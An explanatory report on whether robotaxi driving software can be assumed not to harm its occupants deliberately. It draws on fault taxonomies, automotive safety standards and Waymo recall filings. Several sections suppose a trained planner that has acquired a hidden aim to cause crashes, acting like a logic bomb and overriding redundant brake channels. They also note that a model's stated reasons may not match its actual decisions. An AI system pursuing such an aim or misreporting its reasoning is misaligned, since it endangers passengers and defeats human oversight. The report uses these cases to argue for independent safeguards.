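# Whether automated driving systems can be assumed not to harm their occupants deliberately

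## How a driving system decides, and what is being assumed about it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving while it is on, with no human supervising. The term comes from J3016, a standard in which SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) follows the standard and uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (streets, speeds, weather) its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car has no such limit.

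The level describes who has to watch the road, and the same software can be used for both driver assistance and automated driving. Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026) noted in October that the Full Self-Driving product in Tesla customers' cars is driver assistance and needs an attentive human. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* describes the Cybercab, the company's two-seat taxi, as a Level 4 vehicle. Yet Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that customers would get the robotaxis' software with version 15, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. That version began to reach customers in November 2026.

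Engineers who assess automated driving systems look for broken parts, limited sensors and bad decisions. They do not usually ask whether the system is trying to hurt its occupants. This report uses "the no-intent assumption" to mean the premise that the system has no aim that harming its occupants would serve. The scope of that assumption depends on how these systems choose actions.

### One lane change

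Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a two-lane carriageway. A lorry 50 metres ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second. A van 40 metres behind, in the left lane, is travelling at 30 metres per second.

The car first has to establish that much through perception. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the longest record of driverless miles, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar gives precise three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Software combines the readings into a picture of what is where and how fast it is moving.

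The system next predicts what the van might do. If the van holds its speed, it gains 5 metres on the car every second and closes the gap in eight seconds. If it speeds up to 35, it closes the gap in about four. A prediction module typically considers several such possibilities and gives each a probability.

Planning then compares things the car could do: brake and stay behind the lorry, move left now, or let the van pass and move left afterwards. Each candidate is a trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point. A planner of the classical kind scores each trajectory τ with a cost function, for instance

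$$J(\tau) = w_1\,\text{risk}(\tau) + w_2\,\text{delay}(\tau) + w_3\,\text{discomfort}(\tau)$$

and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. The weights *w* are numbers that engineers set or fit to data. If a lane change takes five seconds, moving left now is acceptable in the first future and dangerous in the second, so a planner that gives the second future any real probability will probably wait. The occupants' safety enters this calculation only through the terms that stand for it.

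Control, the last stage, turns the chosen trajectory into steering angles and brake forces, measures where the car actually went, and corrects any error. In the Cybercab, these commands travel as electrical signals to the steering and to an electronic actuator on each brake caliper, which replaces hydraulic lines, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, which gives later stages a chance to correct earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that loses the vehicle ahead for one frame because of glare; the tracking software will very likely fill in the missing frame.

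### Modules, single networks, and what anyone can read in them

For years companies built this chain out of separate programs. Waymo had one for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for detecting changes in traffic lights, and says this became impossible to maintain at scale. It now uses fewer, larger trained models. Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi have gone further and use "end-to-end" networks, which Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes as turning raw sensor data into steering commands. Engineers commonly train such a network by imitation, adjusting its parameters until its output resembles recorded human driving. They may then train it further in simulation, where a reward or penalty follows each action.

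Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates, and objected that nobody can easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, and its approach is closer to theirs than the criticism suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the two companies describe their systems in closely similar ways. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. Its components are trained together and pass each other learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, which other software can check.

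This matters for the no-intent assumption because the two designs allow different kinds of evidence. An engineer can read a hand-written cost function line by line and confirm that no term rewards an injury. A trained network can't be checked this way, so anyone who says it has no harmful aim is inferring this from its training and its behavior so far. That inference may be a good one, but it is weaker evidence than reading the function directly.

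Language seems to offer a way to make a driving system's decisions readable again. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces an action, which for driving is a trajectory. Developers usually build a VLA on a model already trained on large amounts of general text and images, and that training covers some things that rarely appear in driving data. Some VLAs also produce written reasons for their actions.

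Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, to advise its driving system about unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear, the model can signal that the car should turn round or go another way. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so it leaves fast reactions to a separate component that works from the combined data from the car's sensors.

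In NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, the language model is more directly involved in driving. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, the newest model has 32 billion parameters, up from 10 billion, and outputs trajectories, manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lanes, and "chain-of-causation" traces that explain them. Developers can use it to train smaller models that run inside a vehicle.

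A taxi running the carmaker XPENG's second-generation vision-language-action model (VLA) is already carrying passengers in China. XPENG won approval in October 2026 to run a Level 4 demonstration service throughout Guangzhou, at first for people with invitation codes, according to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026). XPENG removed the step that translated the scene into language, and the car now responds in under 80 milliseconds, according to techAU's *XPENG’s first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line*. A system labeled "vision-language-action" therefore may not state the reasons for its decisions.

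The reasons a model states for its driving may not be the ones behind its decisions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control among the field's unsolved problems. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues studied two Alpamayo models and found that under corrupted inputs the stated reasoning and the path were only weakly correlated. Either could change while the other stayed nearly the same. This result is limited to disturbed inputs and one maker's models, but it is enough to rule out treating a sentence like "slowing for the lorry" as a log of the decision. The model produces that sentence as a second output alongside the trajectory, so a reassuring explanation is little evidence of what the system is aiming at.

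### What the occupant can do

A person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car can take the wheel, but a growing number of robotaxis don't have one. Tesla's Cybercab has carried the public in Austin since September 2026 and in Dallas since 19 November, and Tesla has invited a few private buyers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The US road-safety regulator is examining how Tesla certified the vehicle. In July, Zoox got permission to charge for rides in its robotaxi, which also has no steering wheel, according to Funk and O'Neil's *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (2026).

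Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) is unusually specific about the control riders still have. Pressing the Stop button between the ceiling lights makes what Tesla calls an "immediate pull over request", ends the ride and opens a call to support staff. Riders can also make a milder version of the request through the touchscreen or phone app. The car is then supposed to stop at the roadside as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway.

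If the car does not stop, or the danger is imminent, the occupant can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically and causes the car to end the trip and stop in its lane. At highway speed, however, the same pull may only start another pull-over. The mechanical part of the arrangement ends at the door latch: a human hand can open the door of a moving Cybercab, but the braking is still up to the car. (Riders have also found a hidden joystick on the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* says that the two who posted videos of it could not move the car with it.)

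According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), an occupant who presses "Pull Over" hears from a support worker, who confirms the request, and the vehicle stops only when conditions indicate that it is safe. An overhead emergency button calls the same support staff, who can request a pull-over or bring in first responders. Waymo's riders can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car then looks for a safe spot, according to Waymo's *In-car features*.

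These controls are all requests, and the vehicle, sometimes with a remote worker's help, determines when and where to carry them out. There are good reasons for this. A frightened or drunk passenger who could brake hard at 110 km/h would endanger everyone nearby, and Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a fatal accident.

### Three readings of the assumption

People who rely on the no-intent assumption can be relying on quite different things.

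The assumption can be a factual claim that no driving system now on the road has an aim that harming its occupants would serve. This is very probably true. Waymo says that it trains its driver models towards safe, comfortable and lawful driving, and Tesla, XPENG and NVIDIA have announced no objective for their systems that an injury would advance. These are the makers' own accounts, and for a trained network they describe the training rather than the result. But there is no positive evidence that any system has such an aim.

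Assuming that a driving system won't deliberately harm its occupants can also be a simplification in safety analysis, where an analyst lists the possible sources of harm and leaves this one out. Zhang and colleagues count malfunctions, gaps in the specification, performance limits, misbehaviour by other road users, and conditions outside the design domain. They point out that traditional functional safety "assumes that the design intent of the system is safe", so that a car which follows its specification does no harm. This fails for automated driving, they explain, because no specification covers every road and learned functions have limits. They therefore add the gaps and limits to the list, but not a system that works against its passengers.

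Leaving out deliberate harm makes it possible to multiply failure rates. If two independent braking channels each fail on one trip in 10,000, both fail on one trip in 100 million. The multiplication holds only because a failure in one channel does not make a failure in the other more likely. Software that controlled both channels and aimed to crash would withhold both at once, so the second channel would add no protection. A simplification like this can be useful without being true, but only if what it leaves out would not have changed the answer.

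Finally, a design can rely on the assumption, when some protection works only if the driving software carries it out. The Cybercab's Stop button, as Tesla describes it, comes close to this. Waymo's cars have a layer that relies less on the assumption, in which separate software checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop". Such a layer could stop a dangerous trajectory regardless of what produced it. It is less clear how independent the layer is, because Waymo says the main model also generates signals for validating trajectories.

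Even if a driving system never aims to harm its occupants, it can be unwise to design a car on that assumption. Two hypothetical cars have identical planning software, which does not aim to harm anyone. In car A, the stop button sends a request to the planner. In car B, it also starts a small separate controller that brakes in lane if the car has not begun to slow within two seconds. At dusk, a passenger sees floodwater across the road and presses the button. The planner has misclassified the smooth surface as wet asphalt. In car A, it accepts the request, finds a good lay-by 300 metres ahead and drives towards it through the flood. In car B, the planner responds in the same way, but the separate controller detects that the car has not slowed and stops it before it reaches the water.

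The chance that the planner fails to carry out an urgent stop has two parts:

$$q = q_{\text{deliberate}} + q_{\text{other}}$$

The factual claim reduces the first part of *q* to zero but doesn't change the second, which includes misread water, frozen processes, botched updates and commands from an intruder. The designer of car A needed all of *q* to be small, but had an argument only about the first part.

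Car A has the further disadvantage that the factual claim it depends on covers only the current software, so someone has to establish the claim again for each new version. Tesla said that version 15 upgraded every part of its driving network, as Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reported, whereas the wiring behind a stop button normally stays as it was when the car left the factory. If whoever checks the claim gets it wrong once, car A has no protection.

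Car B has risks of its own. On a crowded motorway, its extra controller might halt the car in front of a lorry that cannot stop. If nervous passengers turn out to be far more common than planners that misjudge an urgent stop, the controller could injure more people than it saves. A designer might reasonably let the planner choose the stopping place in nearly every case, but it is hard to defend a car whose brakes can be applied only through the planner.

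## How safety engineering classifies faults

A planner might fail to carry out an urgent stop because it misread floodwater or because an intruder sent it commands. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gave engineers a common vocabulary for classifying such causes. The paper was written for both dependability researchers, who studied breakdowns and mistakes, and security researchers, who studied attackers. The two groups had worked mostly apart, and the paper notes that dependability research had left out malice. Its taxonomy includes malicious faults, so it is a sensible place to look for a category that would fit a car with a harmful aim.

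### From fault to failure

A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A robotaxi's service is, roughly, to carry people where they asked to go without injuring anyone. A *failure* is an event in which the system departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error.

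Suppose a technician replaces a robotaxi's windscreen and leaves the forward camera, which sits 1.4 metres above the road, tilted half a degree too high. The tilt is the fault, and it is dormant while the car is parked. On the road, the software calculates distance from how far below the horizon a vehicle's tyres appear, so the tilt makes a car 60 metres ahead appear to be 44 metres ahead. The stored value of 44 is the error. A failure occurs if the planner acts on that value and brakes hard for no reason.

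Many errors never cause a collision. If a camera misjudges a distance, software may compare its estimate with the radar's direct measurement and discard the camera's. How long an error lasts also matters, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). The car can recover if its detector misses an obstacle in a single frame, but it can crash if the detector keeps missing the obstacle.

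The chain repeats at every level of the system. Delivering "44 metres" is a failure of the perception software and an external fault for the planner that receives the number. An investigator could also trace the causes back from the tilt to the technician, then to the garage's training budget. Somebody has to decide where to stop, which may be why the definition includes the word "adjudged".

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which can differ from its written specification. A service can meet the specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. People may recognise this only after damage has occurred, and they may disagree about it.

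### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

The taxonomy sorts every fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values.

| Viewpoint | Possible values | The tilted camera |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development / operational | operational |
| System boundary | internal / external | external |
| Cause | natural / human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware / software | hardware |
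| Objective | malicious / non-malicious | non-malicious |
| Intent | deliberate / non-deliberate | non-deliberate |
| Capability | accidental / incompetence | accidental, if the technician was qualified |
| Persistence | permanent / transient | permanent, until someone corrects it |

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many of them make no sense. Cosmic radiation that flips a bit in a memory chip has no objective, intent or competence. Intent and capability don't apply to malicious faults either, because the objective already settles the matter. Those two rules alone leave

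$$(1 + 1 + 2 \times 2) \times 2^4 = 96$$

combinations. The bracket counts natural faults, malicious faults and the four kinds of human-made fault without malice, and 2⁴ covers the other four viewpoints. Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 combinations likely: 5 natural, 6 malicious, and 20 human-made but not malicious. They allow that more may turn up.

A developer can use this list to decide which classes of fault a system has to withstand. Under the taxonomy, wrongly omitting a class is itself a fault in the specification. Leaving out deliberate harm by the driving system is therefore a fault unless the omission is justified.

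### Objective, intent and capability

A wrong number can come about in four very different ways. For example, a planner might calculate stopping distances from a stored value for tyre grip on wet roads. If the stored value is 0.7 but the correct one is 0.4, the planner calculates a stopping distance of about 46 metres at 25 metres per second, when the vehicle actually needs about 80.

Perhaps an engineer mistyped the number and never noticed. Avižienis and colleagues call this a *mistake*, an unintended action that the person is unaware of. A mistake is non-malicious and non-deliberate.

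Or perhaps the engineer knew that 0.7 was optimistic, but her team chose it to give passengers a smoother ride after they complained that the car braked far too early in the rain. This is a *bad decision*, which the taxonomy classes as deliberate but not malicious. Such faults usually come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after something goes wrong. One real example is a driving system, since recalled, that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

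A third possibility is that nobody on the team understood tyres. Mistakes and bad decisions can both come from *incompetence*, meaning that people lacked the professional ability to do the job they took on. Avižienis and colleagues added this category because calling every non-malicious error an accident would hide a common cause of harm. They expect a board of inquiry or a court to decide which errors count as incompetence. They say whole organisations can also be incompetent, and cite the American project to replace the country's air traffic control system, which failed after wasting $1.5 billion.

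Finally, an engineer with a grudge might have entered 0.7 to make cars crash, which would be a *malicious fault*. If the engineer had instead hidden code that changed the value on a chosen date, that code would be a logic bomb, one of several kinds of malicious logic in the taxonomy. An outsider who broke in and changed the number would be making an intrusion attempt.

In all four cases, the car has the same number in memory and leaves the road at the same bend, so an engineer who examined only the car could not tell the cases apart. She would need emails, test records and perhaps a confession to classify the fault.

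In this taxonomy, a deliberate fault is one that somebody introduced through an intended action, usually without wishing to hurt anyone. Deliberate harm, in which injury is the aim or a means to it, is closer to the taxonomy's term "malicious".

Faults introduced without malice cause many system failures. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, attributes roughly 60% of these failures in ordinary computer systems to development faults. In larger controlled systems such as airliners, the people who operate and maintain the system cause more of these failures than development faults do, at 40–50%. The figures are more than twenty years old and do not cover cars.

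### Whose objective it is

In all of these classes, the objective, intent and capability belong to people. Avižienis and colleagues define a malicious fault by the objective "of the developer or of the humans interacting with the system". A system can contain a fault, pass on an error or fail, but the taxonomy has no category for the system's own objectives.

The paper describes intruders as "malicious entities (humans and other systems)" and includes malicious software among its examples, so a computer virus can be an intruder. But the virus comes from outside the system under study, and a person normally wrote it to do damage, so there is still a human objective behind it.

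The 2004 fault taxonomy predicts that some challenges will arrive unexpectedly, perhaps as "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It attributes such surprises to people building systems too complex to understand. It lists new forms of human malice separately, among the challenges that are easier to predict. It therefore treats HAL as a problem of complexity and gives it no class of its own. That was reasonable in 2004, when the only known example was fictional.

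The paper's definition of trust is useful here even without such a class. It defines trust as "accepted dependence", which can be unthinking or unwilling, and measures one system's trust in another by how little provision the first makes for the second's failures. If a car's stop button only sends a request to the planner, the car's designers have trusted the planner completely in this sense, even if they never considered what it might aim at.

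### How the standards divide the work

Car makers work from standards, each of which covers some of the causes of harm. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

**ISO 26262** covers functional safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm that results from malfunctioning behaviour. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or "unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent", which includes both broken chips and software bugs.

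The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The draft still covers only malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system drives when nothing has gone wrong. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the next edition would be published in 2027.

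**ISO 21448**, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, which can make a car dangerous although nothing in it is broken. They take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as a rule that makes the car brake too gently in some situation. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. Either can stay hidden until a *triggering condition* exposes it. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, bad weather or an object's unusual appearance causes a detector to miss the object.

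The 2022 edition remains in force, though ISO marked it for revision in October 2025. ISO's French-language entry for the standard, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the second edition as an approved project.

**ISO/SAE 21434**, the cybersecurity standard (ISO, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), applies from a vehicle's first concept to its decommissioning. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment, which SAE Update (2021) describes as determining how far a threat scenario can affect a road user. Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the first will be in use for some time.

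Misuse is close to the boundary between safety and security. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, included misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee but excluded "feature abuse", in which somebody intentionally alters how the system operates. Under this division, safety covers a driver who misunderstands what driver assistance can do, but not one who fits a device to defeat the attention monitor.

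**UL 4600** is specific to autonomous vehicles and has a wider scope. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the standard counts injury to people and damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. It also covers the total risk from the vehicle, whereas the usual industry practice is to reduce each hazard separately and call the car safe once each is acceptable.

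**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the two older safety standards to AI components based on trained models. It extends ISO 26262 to cover an AI system's malfunctions and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. It also proposes a causal model for tracing the sources of insufficiencies, but leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, and ISO already lists it for revision.

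### The premise about design intent

ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a departure from what the designers intended, which presumes that a car built exactly as intended will be safe. Zhang and colleagues identified this premise, and Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, criticise it.

ISO 21448 rests on a weaker form of the premise. It allows for gaps in specifications and calls for engineers to search for dangerous scenarios, repeatedly if necessary. But according to Koopman and Widen, it still depends on engineers being able to make the specification complete enough before the car goes on sale. This may be impossible if there are many dangers and each is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 unusual hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million kilometres on average. A test fleet could drive for years without meeting a particular hazard, but a car would meet one of the 10,000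 every 10,000 kilometres on average.

Robotaxis can also cause trouble when they work as designed. When a car cannot work out how to proceed, stopping where it is lowers its own risk of a crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which interfered with emergency crews. None of the city's cases definitely led to an injury, but a car that blocks a fire engine can increase danger elsewhere.

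Koopman and Widen therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. Keeping risk low would be one constraint, and others would come from law, ethics and the people who may suffer the losses. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many pedestrians would object to it, even though it would be acceptable if only total deaths counted. The new definitions also have a practical purpose, because companies that mainly want to comply have an incentive to read vague terms in whatever way costs least.

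These criticisms are persuasive, but they concern a different weakness from the no-intent assumption. Koopman and Widen argue that designers may intend the wrong thing or fail to foresee road conditions. They find gaps in how the definitions treat unfamiliar environments, a car's enforcement of its own limits, its effects on others, and legal and ethical constraints. They do not include the possibility that a trained system has acquired an aim its designers never had. Their definition of a loss would still cover the victims of such a system, because it applies regardless of who or what is to blame.

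### One hard stop under five standards

Hazard analysis starts from what a vehicle could do wrong and looks for causes later. An analyst takes a function such as braking and applies a list of *guide words* to it. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) lists "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". For braking, these produce no braking, late braking, too much braking and so on. The analyst discards combinations that make no sense and asks what harm each of the others could do.

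Abbaspour and colleagues had four engineers analyse an emergency braking system with help from a generative model, while another four did the same by hand. The assisted group's 18 hazardous scenarios include one in which the system detects an obstacle that isn't there, brakes at full force on a highway and causes a rear-end collision.

ISO 26262 rates a scenario like this by severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The resulting grade is an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard presents the grades in a table, but they follow a simple sum:

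$$S + E + C = 10 \Rightarrow \text{D}, \quad 9 \Rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 8 \Rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 7 \Rightarrow \text{A}$$

Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The false obstacle received a C, one step below the strictest grade. Koopman and Widen point out that controllability is an awkward measure for a car without a driver. But in this scenario, the driver of the vehicle behind may be able to brake or swerve.

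A robotaxi travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway with nothing in front of it might brake as hard as it can, and a lorry following too closely might run into the back of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call this braking "Unintended Hard Braking". The standard that applies depends on why the robotaxi braked.

| Standard | A cause of the hard stop that it would cover |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A damaged controller applies full braking force although the planner requested none |
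| ISO 21448 | Every part works, but the radar reflection from an overhead sign resembles a stationary car |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An intruder sends a forged braking command |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A trained detector reports a car that isn't there, because its training data included too few overhead signs |
| UL 4600 | Any of these, since the safety case must show that the total risk is acceptable |

The rows overlap. For example, a bad detector falls under ISO 21448 at the vehicle level and under ISO/PAS 8800 when engineers look inside the trained model.

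### Where a harmful aim would fall

Suppose instead that the controller was sound, no intruder was involved, and the perception software correctly detected an empty road ahead and a lorry close behind. The planner braked to cause a collision with the lorry, because its training had somehow left it with an aim that the collision served. This scenario is hypothetical, but it is the one the no-intent assumption excludes.

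The wording of ISO 26262 arguably covers a system that brakes in order to harm its occupants. The designers did not intend the braking, so it was a malfunction, and engineers could record it as a systematic software fault. An analyst using ISO 21448 could call it an insufficiency of specification, because the training objective failed to rule out such behaviour. The term in ISO/PAS 8800 would be "output insufficiency". The cybersecurity standard fits less well, because there is no attacker unless somebody planted the aim. Under UL 4600, the classification would depend largely on whether the people writing the safety case thought of such behaviour, since they have considerable freedom to define "safe".

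A harmful aim would therefore fall into an existing category under several standards, but those categories also include faults that behave quite differently.

The 2004 taxonomy shows this clearly. Its classes depend on people, and in this story nobody wanted a crash. The fault would be a development fault, internal, human-made, in software, non-malicious, non-deliberate and permanent. Avižienis and colleagues give exactly that classification to an unchecked buffer, a common programming slip in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. But an unchecked buffer does not wait for a lorry. The planner would behave more like a logic bomb, which stays dormant until its conditions arrive and then does damage. Judged by its origin it is an honest mistake, and judged by its behaviour it is closer to sabotage. (Engineers do have a name, Byzantine failure, for a component that appears to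 fail differently to different users, but that describes the outputs and leaves the cause open.)

The difference affects estimates of risk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish the conditions that make a system misbehave from those in which the misbehaviour does harm, while recognising that one condition can do both. Say a car brakes hard for no reason once every 100,000 kilometres, and has another vehicle dangerously close behind it 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the dangerous combination occurs once in 2 million kilometres:

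$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

If the planner brakes because a vehicle is close behind, the 5% no longer applies. Every one of those hard stops is dangerous, so the rate is twenty times higher. Ordinary faults can also produce such a link, for instance if heavy traffic confuses the radar, and a careful analyst would look for one in the data. A system that aimed to harm its occupants would create the link deliberately, and might do so in situations that no one had tested.

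The type of fault also affects the choice of protection. Avižienis and colleagues stress that any backup depends on an assumption about which faults it must tolerate. Two identical computers protect against a random chip failure but not against a reproducible design fault, because both contain it. Engineers may therefore build the second channel to a separate design, but even this adds no protection if a planner with a harmful aim controls both channels, as in the earlier brake example.

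It is reasonable to argue that the classification should stay as it is. Guide words do not depend on causes, so "more braking than needed" is listed as a hazard whether it results from a faulty chip, a misread shadow or a deliberate aim. A safeguard that limits needless braking when a vehicle is close behind would work in every case, provided the planner could not switch it off. Adding a class for deliberate harm, which may never have happened, would take time that engineers could spend on sensor failures that are known to occur.

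This is mostly right about single actions but less so about combinations, because guide words usually lead an analyst through one deviation at a time. Braking hard, delaying the brake lights and ignoring the stop button might each look tolerable alone. An analyst has little reason to study all three together if their causes are unrelated, because unrelated faults almost never coincide. Security analysts do study such combinations, because an attacker can choose them.

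## Decisions that are plausible but wrong

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Drivers in the United States generally have to wait until the arm folds away, because children may be crossing. Other Waymo cars did the same over the following weeks, and in December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

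Waymo had designed its system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was holding the bus up. Waymo said the car then "reasoned that it should proceed". No part had failed, and the sensors for detecting pedestrians remained "fully functional". There were no collisions, but the behaviour led to 12 citations.

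This was a *wrong decision*, an action that makes sense given what the system perceived and the priorities its makers gave it, but is unsafe. Getting out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but here it was dangerous because the bus was waiting for children.

### How a wrong decision differs from a malfunction

In a malfunction, by contrast, something broke or was built wrongly. For example, another robotaxi could stop for a school bus and roll forward because a corroded connector interrupts the signal when its planner commands the brakes to hold. Either car would put a child stepping off the bus in the same danger.

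An engineer would treat the two cars differently. The second car can often detect its own fault, because it measures less brake force than it commanded. The first car has no such mismatch to detect, because it moved exactly as its planner commanded. (Waymo left blank the space on the regulator's form for any warning that the defect might give.) A new connector would fix the second car. Replacing every part of the first wouldn't help, because it and every other car running the same software would still pull away from the next school bus. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

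The boundary between a wrong decision and a malfunction is not sharp. Someone could argue that Waymo built the August prediction software wrongly, which would make the school-bus behaviour a malfunction. A more useful test is whether each component did roughly the job its designers gave it, and whether the action followed sensibly from the components' outputs. Even a good predictor will sometimes be wrong about a bus. Most wrong decisions would count as functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448, but the American recall form has only the word "defect" for both.

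### Between the cones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, describes how, in the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. One car entered a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April, all after passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles.

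According to the filing, the system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is an error in priorities, which the car may have made despite perceiving the road fairly accurately. Failing to recognise the construction zone is an error in perception, and the car may have made it even though its priorities were fine.

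A cost function like the one in the lane-change example can produce both mistakes. Suppose a car is in a freeway lane that is about to end. It can stay there and brake among merging lorries, or pass between two cones into the empty lane alongside. The planner estimates a 2% chance of a collision if the car stays and 0.5% if it takes the empty lane, and it adds a penalty equivalent to 1% for crossing a line of cones. The empty lane scores 1.5%, so the planner chooses it. With a penalty of 2%, the car would have stayed in its lane. If the software doesn't recognise the cones as a closure, it adds no penalty and the empty lane scores 0.5%. In both cases the 0.5% estimate is too low, because there may be workers or a parked lorry around the next bend. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's filing contains no equivalent figures.

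Once the car is in the closed lane, the road ahead looks clear, so a planner that has not recognized the closure will probably drive at normal freeway speed.

Waymo's remedy addressed each part of this. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in such zones and enabled its remote staff to help more. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. No injuries or deaths were reported, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

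The filing omits whether anyone was aboard, but at least one of the cars probably had passengers. In *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, Johns (2026) interviewed Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident who was riding on Highway 101 when his car reached a construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and officers shouted "Stop Waymo".

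Slade was travelling home from San Mateo with his fiancée, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. When the car struggled with the merge, they expected it to pull over. "Then it accelerated to highway speeds down this construction lane," he said. He put its speed at 70 mph and said it accelerated for roughly 20 seconds. At a steady 70 mph, it would have covered about 600 metres in that time. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

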